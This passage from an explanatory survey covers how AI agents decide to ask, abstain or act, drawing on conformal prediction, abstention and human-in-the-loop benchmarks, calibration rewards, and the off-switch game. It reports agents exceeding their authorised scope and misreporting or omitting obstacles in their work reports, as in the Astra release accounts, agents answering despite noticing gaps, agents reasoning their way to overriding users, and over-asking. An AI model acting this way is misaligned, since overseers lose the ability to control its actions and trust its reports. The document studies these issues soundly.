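Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid having to describe the shift at all. Their method makes the sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. It changes the error rate used to build the next set by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate in use for case t, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right option and 0 if not. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the rate in use by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one case in ten is a miss.

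Whatever the data, the average error rate over T cases differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

If the rate starts at 0.1, this limit is 0.18 after 1,000 cases and 0.018 after 10,000, so the guarantee allows an average error rate of up to 28% over the first 1,000 cases.

It also allows errors to cluster. Suppose the assistant has 800 easy requests in a row. The rate in use rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the sets shrink and the assistant asks less often. If conditions then change, there can be up to 112 consecutive misses before the rate falls below zero and the sets include every option. The average error rate over all 912 cases would still be 12%, close to the target, despite that run of misses. A larger step size shortens such a run but makes the sets fluctuate more.

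Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage stayed near 90%, while a version with a fixed rate often ended up far from that level. In this test, the correct answer became known every day, whatever the forecast was, but an agent that cancels a meeting without asking may never learn whether it cancelled the right one.

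If the agent treated silence as success, each unnoticed error would raise the success rate it relies on, and it would ask even less often as its accuracy fell. Most adaptive methods also need the correct answer after every case, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), though some can learn from partial feedback, such as seeing the correct answer only when their prediction set contained it.

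### Random queries instead of feedback

Skalse and colleagues designed a method for agents that get no feedback on their own decisions. For each case, the method chooses at random, regardless of the input, whether to produce a set or ask for the right answer. It uses each answer to calculate how every candidate threshold would have performed on that case. As in the audit, each queried case stands for many others, so the estimates are right on average even though nobody checks the decisions the agent makes alone.

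For a stream of T cases, the method queries a share of T^(−1/3), which is 10% of 1,000 cases, about 5% of 10,000 and 1% of a million. The expected coverage can fall short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate as this share. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing more cleverly when to query can't improve this guarantee in the worst case, though it may help when the data have a pattern, such as most errors occurring in payments.

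The guarantee again holds only on average, so errors can still cluster. It also assumes that the whole sequence of cases, however unfavourable, is fixed in advance. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who changes tactics after watching the agent, or an agent whose own actions change the tasks it receives next.

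## Measuring and training the ability to ask and abstain

Most tests of language models encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions will score about 30 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of grading is one reason models confidently state falsehoods, because developers choose and train models for high scores.

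Penalising errors changes the incentive to answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, for example, the threshold rule makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. But the models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested hardly responded to an announced penalty, so it probably has to apply during training as well.

### Recognising questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathered 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed doubt or asked for clarification, so their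 scores don't separate asking from other kinds of abstention. A small language model classified the responses, and matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

None of the 20 models did well on every test set. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

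Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were based on, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on unanswerable questions. They abstained less even on maths and science problems, although s1.1 became more accurate on the problems that had answers. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, while its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

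The researchers suspect that the training reward is the cause. A model trained on maths problems with checkable answers is rewarded for the right number but not for identifying a problem as unsolvable. Results from Tülu 3, a family of models with a public version from each stage of training, fit this explanation. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages and got worse in the last, which rewards verifiably correct answers.

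The models often identified the problem but answered anyway, and their written reasoning contained more doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. Adding instructions on when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them abstain much more often on answerable questions.

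### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but later tests have found similar problems. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than 83 people who judged a sample of the same kinds of question. The models tended to write more when a question had no answer, while the people took about as long over both kinds. The models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on.

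*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions for robots. GPT-5.4 abstained less when it used more reasoning effort, and its smaller versions abstained about as often as the full one.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows why a high rate of abstention is not evidence of good judgement. The researchers gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. With the right answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average.

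Astra had the largest increase, 11 points. If half of the questions lacked a right answer, someone using Astra's abstentions to identify those questions would be correct about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This low accuracy is partly excusable, because a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain in both versions. But the models differ mostly in how readily they abstain, not in how well they detect a missing answer.

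### Gaps that appear during the work

These tests mostly put the flaw in the question, but an agent may discover that something is missing only after it has started the task. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which Scale AI published in April, tests this situation with 150 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD that require an agent to answer a question by writing a database query.

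Human annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42% were missing information, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Another 36% were ambiguities, such as which countries belong to "the Middle East". The remaining 22% were contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California schools that named southern ones. The agent had a tool for asking a simulated human questions.

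Most of the gaps were not visible at the start. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description and the question tool.

Elfeki and colleagues score questions with two proportions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines them:

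Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Asking about everything therefore scores badly, and so does asking a single good question, because it misses the other four gaps.

The table compares success when the agent had all the information with success when it had to ask. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passed.

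| Model | Success, full information | Success, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| *Coding tasks* | | | | | |
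| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Success falls so steeply partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Database tasks have about four gaps each. If Opus 4.6 finds each gap with a probability of 0.61, independently of the others, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it would find all four at least once on 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual success rate of 39%. An agent that found 90% of the gaps would find all four in 66% of attempts, so getting moderately better at noticing gaps would make an agent much more successful.

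The benchmark doesn't measure how often agents fail on ordinary work. Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model could usually pass with full information. Every task in the benchmark is missing necessary information, so asking nothing is never the best policy.

The simulated human is also less helpful than a colleague would be. It is a language model that compares each question with a list of registered gaps, then returns the prepared answer if one matches or "irrelevant question" if none does. In a check against human labels, it recognised 91% of valid questions. It rejects questions that are too broad and resolves only one gap per question. A real colleague would probably give a useful reply to some of the questions that lowered Gemini's precision.

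### How the models failed

The researchers had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. When the two GPT models failed, they had usually acted on a mistaken belief without detecting that information was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, while Gemini asked 6.6, many of them too vague to match a specific piece of missing information.

Claude more often noticed that it was stuck. Elfeki and colleagues looked at "alignment" failures on database tasks, where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. Claude recognised the problem but still submitted an answer in 9 of 20 such runs (45%) when it had no tool for asking, and in 8 of 20 when it had one. The sample is small, but the pattern resembles that of the reasoning models that express doubt and then answer anyway.

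### Instructions and later scores

Some of these failures come from the software around the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in the products that programmers use, which come with their own instructions and question tools. Some of these instructions discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 3%.

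The researchers then added their own question tool and detailed instructions on when to ask. Codex improved most when the instructions said it had to ask or it would fail. Its success rate rose to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. With similar wording, Claude Code reached only 12%. It responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code, and its best result was 15%.

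An agent that goes from 7% to 53% because of a change in its instructions could already ask useful questions but lacked a good default for when to ask them. However, the instructions that worked here suit tasks in which some information is always missing. On tasks that are fully specified, an agent told to ask would interrupt people unnecessarily, though Trinh and colleagues didn't test this.

Newer models score much higher on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, with 27.7% of all tasks passed. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, MuseSpark 1.3 at 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. Scale Labs doesn't name the measure in the later ranking, but it is presumably the same one.

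If so, the best model now does about as well when it has to ask as Opus 4.6 did with full information, 80% across the two kinds of task. A model must resolve every gap to pass, so most of the improvement must come from finding more gaps, unless newer models can now guess the missing values. Full-information scores have probably risen too, so models may still do somewhat worse when they have to ask. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and developers may also have trained on similar ones. Even so, the low scores from April no longer describe the best models.

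### Learning which questions help

Ordinary preference training can teach a model not to ask. If people compare a complete answer with a clarifying question, the answer often looks more helpful, because they don't see what would have happened after the question. Several methods therefore simulate the rest of the conversation.

STaR-GATE, by Andukuri and colleagues (2024), works as follows:

1. One language model plays a user with a written profile, which the model in training can't see.
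2. Another model, which can see the profile, writes the ideal response to the user's request.
3. The model in training asks the simulated user questions in several alternative conversations.
4. The researchers measure how probable each conversation makes the ideal response, according to the model in training.
5. They fine-tune the model on the questions from the best conversations and repeat the process.

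Suppose the user wants to cancel the ten o'clock meeting with Sam, and the office assistant's model initially gives cancelling that meeting a probability of 0.7. If it asks "the ten o'clock or the three o'clock?", the user's reply raises the probability to nearly 1. If it asks "would you like me to be polite?", the probability stays at 0.7, so training favours the first question. The researchers also train the model on final responses, because otherwise it might learn only to ask.

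Zhang and Choi (2025) label preferences by simulating future turns. For an ambiguous request, they consider users with different intentions and carry each conversation through to the final answer. If the assistant cancels the ten o'clock meeting without asking, it satisfies the 70% of users who meant that meeting. If it asks first, it can satisfy every user, so asking is labeled as the preferred response. When a request has only one plausible reading, responding directly is just as good and saves a turn.

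To train a model, CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) samples continuations of each possible response with a simulated user. It rewards the response according to how well the whole conversation turns out, including how much the user has to read and write. A question can therefore earn a reward even if it only helps three turns later. This is close to calculating the value of information, except that the calculation happens during training and the trained model asks questions without repeating it.

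### Rewarding questions and abstention directly

Elfeki and colleagues instead rewarded the questions themselves. They trained Qwen3-32B on 120 HiL-Bench tasks of one kind, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that matched a gap and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, they added a reward equal to the share of gaps the model had found. They tested it on 30 other tasks of each kind.

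| Test | Before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, coding | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Success, database | 11% | – | 24% |
| Success, coding | 1% | – | 7% |

The improvement on the other kind of task suggests that the model learned something general about asking. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that it learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. But it may just have learned to ask more and to word its questions in a way the simulated human accepts, which would help on either kind of task. The gain in coding success amounts to about two of the 30 test tasks.

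The reward also implies a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1. A question is worth asking if its chance of finding a gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. That threshold may be sensible when any unfilled gap ruins the task, but a person who gets five useless questions for each useful one would soon stop answering. Developers who use such a reward should base the penalty on how much a question actually burdens the user.

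For abstention, Tsvilodub and colleagues reward a correct response and penalise unnecessary reasoning. Their reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where n is the number of sentences in the model's reasoning and k is the first sentence that notices missing information. Abstaining counts as right when the question has no answer. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences and abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns 0.92. If it writes all 40 and guesses, it earns 0.125.

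Training four small reasoning models this way raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained by an average of 0.175 in the main results (14.7% in the abstract) and made their reasoning 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03, compared with 0.09 under a simple length penalty. Rewarding right responses alone, with no penalty for long reasoning, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 0.02. Much of the improvement may therefore come from including unanswerable problems in training and giving credit for recognising them, as the argument about grading would predict.

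### Rewarding calibrated confidence

An agent can also learn to report an accurate probability and leave the decision to a separate rule. This requires a reward that is highest when the reported confidence c equals the true probability p. The Brier reward,

r = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, has this property. The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is

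p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The average reward is therefore 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². The reported confidence c affects only the last term, which is zero only when c = p, so the average reward is highest when the model reports p. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

A reward that looks reasonable can still fail. The table shows the average reward for a model whose true chance of success is 0.7. In the last column, the reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, instead of the squared difference.

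| Reported confidence | Brier reward | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the plain distance, the model does best by claiming certainty.

If developers use the Brier reward alone, a model can earn more from a nonsensical answer than from an honest attempt. Nonsense given with a confidence of 0 earns the full reward of 1, while an attempt with a 70% chance of being right, reported at 70% confidence, earns 0.79 on average. RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a point for a correct answer. If the model reports the true probability p that its answer is right, the average total is then 1 + p², which is 1.49 for the honest attempt and 1 for the nonsense. The model therefore earns the most on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting how likely that is.

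RLCR scores a single answer. In October 2026, Hathidara applied the same idea to agents, scoring the confidence at every step by whether the whole task succeeded. In the main experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B agent attempted each ALFWorld task six times. The training reward combined the outcome of each attempt with a score for its confidence figures. Hathidara tried four versions of the confidence score, all based on the Brier reward, and a control that rewarded only the correct format.

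Training lowered the agents' expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the control didn't improve. Task success stayed at about 20%. But much of the better calibration came from learning that success is rare. Failing runs last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to runs that succeeded. An agent that reported a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, at best slightly better.

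The comparison is fairer on the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share belonging to successful runs rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after it.

The method may explain why training mainly taught the agent to recognise hard tasks rather than failing attempts. If all six attempts at a task fail, training lowers the agent's confidence at every step, including the first, which teaches it that the task is hard. Only tasks with mixed results can teach it to recognise a failing attempt.

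Even at recognising hard tasks, the trained agents were better mainly because they could do it sooner. At the first step, training raised AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. After three steps, the untrained agent could pick out the easier half of the tasks as well as the trained ones. A developer who can let the agent try a few steps before deciding therefore gains much less from the training.

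Training on recorded runs raised AUROC more, from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. But in two of them, a predictor using only the step number and output length did at least as well. The step counter had also beaten models' forecasts in Lin and colleagues' tests. Proper and improper rewards produced similar AUROCs, but the choice of reward may still matter, because AUROC measures only ranking and a proper rule is supposed to improve calibration.

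### Over-asking and real users

A test that contains many flawed requests can hide over-asking. Suppose an agent asks a question on 80% of incomplete requests and 5% of complete ones. If half of 100 requests are incomplete, it asks 40 useful questions and 2 or 3 useless ones. If only 5 are incomplete, as may happen with a user who writes careful instructions, it asks 4 useful questions and about 5 useless ones. The agent's ability is the same in both cases, but in the second more than half of its questions are useless. About 60% of the examples on which Tsvilodub and colleagues trained their models were unanswerable, and every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so neither result shows how much needless asking or abstaining the same training would cause in ordinary use.

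Some missing information also has a sensible default. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that a person asked "Who is the prime minister?" may name the one in their own country. The models they studied more often invented a typical value for a missing number and calculated with it. Asking is better than inventing the number of students on a campus, but asking which country the user means may only annoy someone who has already said where they live. Training that rewards every question about missing information doesn't teach a model to tell these cases apart.

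Simulated users make asking look better than it is. They reply at once, don't get tired, and know their own preferences because a researcher wrote them down. A model trained with them may ask for details that real people have never considered, or rely on answers that real people would get wrong. Simulated users can also judge differently from real people, as they did in the tests of REVOIR.

CollabLLM has some of the better evidence on this point because it was also tested with real people, who were more satisfied and spent less time than with an ordinary model. Those people were writing documents with the model's help and expected to exchange several messages. Someone who has delegated a task in order to do something else may be less patient. Developers can check for this after release by recording how often a user's answer changes what the agent was about to do.

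## Whether agents should set their own limits

Training can improve an agent's questions and its confidence estimates, but somebody still has to decide how much the agent may do based on them. An agent works out a self-set limit case by case. For example, the office assistant might cancel a small meeting alone but ask about a large one. An external limit is a rule that a developer, employer or user fixes in advance, such as that the assistant must never cancel a meeting with people from outside the company.

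The party that sets a limit doesn't have to be the one that enforces it. A developer can enforce the rule about outsiders with software that blocks the command, or write the rule into the assistant's instructions and rely on the assistant to obey.

### The case for self-set limits

Difficulty often appears only during the work, when it is too late to write a rule about it. Neither the user nor the developer realises that Friday has two meetings with Sam until the assistant opens the calendar. Most of the gaps in HiL-Bench's database tasks could not be seen in the task description, and people who write limits in advance have little more to go on. A rule about actions partly avoids this problem because it does not have to anticipate the difficulty. If the assistant must ask before cancelling any meeting of more than five people, the rule works whatever makes the cancellation doubtful. But the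 same rule lets the assistant cancel the catch-up without asking, because that looks harmless, even when the assistant alone has seen that the user may have meant the review.

The agent also sees the evidence before anyone else. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, reports that the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work by its programming agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stretch was about 45 seconds, but someone who checks only the result of a long one may learn of a problem 45 minutes after the agent could have raised it.

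An agent can encounter evidence of a problem without recognising it, though. The open models that Lin and colleagues tested were, on average, over 80% confident in the first mistake of a run. A separate monitor could read the same record and might notice more. The best reply is that even an agent that recognises only half of its difficulties raises those sooner than a person could, and a monitor can run alongside it. But it is dangerous to treat the agent's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

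The remaining argument is that fixed approval rules interrupt people so often that they approve without reading. The programmer Simon Willison calls confirmation fatigue real and doubts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps makes agents safe. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of agents' requests. That figure alone is weak evidence, because careful readers would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were fine. Showing that people don't read the requests would require knowing how often they approve bad ones.

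A more serious objection is that fatigue is an argument only against rules that require too many approvals. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API appear irreversible. A rule that required approval only for those would interrupt once every 125 calls. But a person overseeing 50 agents that each make 1,000 calls a day would still get 400 requests a day. Even this narrow rule could also depend on a model's judgement, because the irreversible calls have to be identified, and in Anthropic's study Claude did that.

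### The case for external limits

One worry about self-set limits is that the system deciding when to defer is the one whose judgement is in doubt. If the assistant misunderstands which Sam the user means, the same misunderstanding can make it confident. However, an agent could be poor at a task but good at predicting when it will fail, because these are different abilities. The small model trained in *Act or Escalate?* learned only the arithmetic of the threshold rule, though, and still had to be given an accuracy figure. An agent with a reliable record of past results may be fit to apply its own threshold, but people have to collect that record and check that it still applies.

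Training for task success can also reward agents for not asking. Suppose a grader checks only whether the user's Friday afternoon ends up free. An assistant that deletes a colleague's meeting passes, while one that stops to ask for permission fails because it has not finished. Developers can correct this by rewarding good questions, and Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. But the size of the reward then affects how readily the agent asks, so developers partly set the agent's limit without writing it down in a form that users can read. A company that deploys the agent can discover the limit only by testing it.

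The last argument concerns responsibility. If the assistant cancels a meeting and the company loses a client, somebody has to explain why the assistant could do that alone. The agent can't pay compensation or lose its job. Defenders of self-set limits can rightly answer that the company is responsible either way, just as an employer is responsible for staff who use their discretion. But an employer can point to the instructions an employee received and a record of good decisions. "The model was 96% confident" is a poor explanation if nobody checked how often the model is right when it reports that confidence. A written limit also lets an outsider see afterwards whether the agent exceeded it. This is a reason to set some external limit, but not to deny the agent all discretion within it.

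### Confidence is not permission

An agent can be sure that an action will work and still lack permission to take it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to free up Friday afternoon, when a colleague has scheduled a project review. The assistant may be 99.9% sure that it can delete the review from the shared calendar, and may even be sure that the user would be pleased, but the colleague still has the right to decide whether to cancel it.

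The threshold rule misses this because it counts a loss only when the action goes wrong. Acting without permission does harm even when the action works, since it takes a decision away from the person entitled to make it. Let k be that harm. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p)c_w + k, and acting is cheaper than asking only when

p > 1 − (c_l − k)/c_w.

With a review cost of 5 and an error cost of 100, the threshold is 0.95 when k is 0 and 0.98 when k is 3. When k is 5 or more, no confidence is high enough. Raising the error cost instead of k would keep the threshold below 1, so a sufficiently confident agent would always pass it.

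An agent can also be unsure whether it has permission to act. The expected harm is then k, the harm of acting without permission, times the probability that it lacks permission. If k is 100 and that probability is 10%, the expected harm is 10 and the agent should ask. The probability depends on what the people in charge have allowed, not on whether they would like the outcome.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks in internal tests without checking back, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, it also misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes used external tools or services even when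 that could be unsafe. However, it had become less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

The case shows that an agent can get worse at staying within its authority while getting better at finishing tasks. This fits the argument that training agents to succeed rewards them for not asking, but OpenAI had not established the cause when the reports appeared. The reports also include no confidence figures or violation rate. The model may have been certain it would succeed and disregarded its limits, or misjudged what it was allowed to do.

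The problem does not simply grow with capability either. GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope than its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which matters to anyone who uses such reports to decide how much freedom to give it.

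### The off-switch game

An agent may have a reason to defer even when nobody forces it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when it does, using a model in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims for the best outcome for the person but is unsure of U, the action's value to that person. Switching off is worth 0.

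| Robot's choice | Person would allow the action | Person would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U. Compared with the better of the other two choices, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the office assistant is considering cancelling the project review. It thinks cancelling is worth 10 to the user with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A perfectly rational user allows the cancellation only if it is good, so waiting for the user's decision is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The gain of 6 comes entirely from the cases in which the user stops a mistake, so it shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident.

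| Assistant's confidence | Gain if the user never errs | Gain if the user errs 5% of the time | User error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0% |

If the user is rational, waiting for the user's decision is never worse than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information can't make a decision worse on average. But an agent that is certain what the user wants gains nothing by waiting, and if the user makes any errors, the agent expects to do better by ignoring the user.

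The last two columns assume that the user errs equally often whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose decisions reflect the action's value. The second is the loss the robot would expect if those overrides were random. As the robot's uncertainty falls to zero, the first term disappears and only the loss remains.

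They describe a case where deferring is wrong, in which a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reanalyses the problem as a game of incomplete information and also stresses that a robot can't always trust a person to be rational.

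Human error is therefore a good reason for some agents to overrule some people. But an agent uses its own beliefs to calculate the gain from waiting, and those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose the assistant believes that cancelling the review is 99% likely to be good, the true figure is 70%, and the user errs 5% of the time. The assistant expects to lose 0.3 by waiting, but would actually gain 5.4. It would bypass the user in the kind of case where the user's check is most useful. If the user's real goal is not among those the assistant considers possible, further refusals may not help, because the assistant can attribute each one to user error.

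Whether the robot should wait also depends on how it models the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot treats the person's decisions as random, it gains nothing by waiting instead of choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. They leave a fuller study of inaccurate models to later work. They also acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

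Programming the robot to be more uncertain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its incentive to defer but make it less useful. In the simulations, the robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. The game thus gives developers a reason to build agents with well-founded doubts about what people want, but not to leave the off switch under the agent's control, since an overconfident agent would have the weakest incentive to preserve it.

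### Asking less often without risking a catastrophe

The off-switch game has only one decision. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that makes a long series of decisions, any of which could cause irreparable harm, and can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding a catastrophe in every round.

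This goal leaves almost no room for trial and error. To have a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, the agent can run an average risk of failure of only about one in 100,000 per round. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees in effect try every possible behaviour, and they assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also give an algorithm whose rate of questions and regret both approach zero as the number of rounds grows, provided the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online model. Regret here is how far the agent falls short of the mentor's policy. Learnable roughly means that, if mistakes were harmless, an algorithm could learn to predict the mentor's choices from a stream of cases,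 with its share of errors approaching zero.

A small example shows why the class matters. Suppose the user allows the assistant to cancel meetings of up to a certain number of people, and that number is somewhere from 1 to 100. The assistant starts with 100 possible rules and asks only when the remaining rules give different answers about a meeting. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the assistant never needs more than 99 questions and never cancels a meeting it shouldn't. Ninety-nine questions is about 10% of 1,000 requests but only 0.01% of a million. If the user instead decided each case in a way that no limited set of rules could capture, the assistant would learn nothing about the next meeting from 1,000 answers and would have to keep asking. The theorem covers much richer classes than these 100 rules, but it needs the same kind of restriction.

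In this example, the guarantee fails if the true rule is not on the list. If the user actually cares about who is attending, the assistant may settle on a number that happens to fit the early answers, stop asking and then cancel the wrong meetings. The agent also needs a mentor who is available when it asks and whose own policy is safe, because an agent with low regret relative to a careless mentor can still be unsafe. The results describe long-run behavior, so we can infer little from them about the first fifty requests.

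The theorem therefore supports giving an agent more independence as it learns, but only after someone has chosen a suitable mentor and a class of rules that contains the mentor's policy. An agent that chose the class itself could leave out that policy, just as the agent in the off-switch game could leave out the user's real goal.

### How often deployed agents stop themselves

Anthropic's study examined ordinary use of Claude Code in a sample of 500,000 sessions. Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and both happened more often on more complex tasks. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. It also asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it on those tasks, according to a summary of the study reposted by CFA UK, a professional body for the investment industry. The table shows the most common reasons,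 as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
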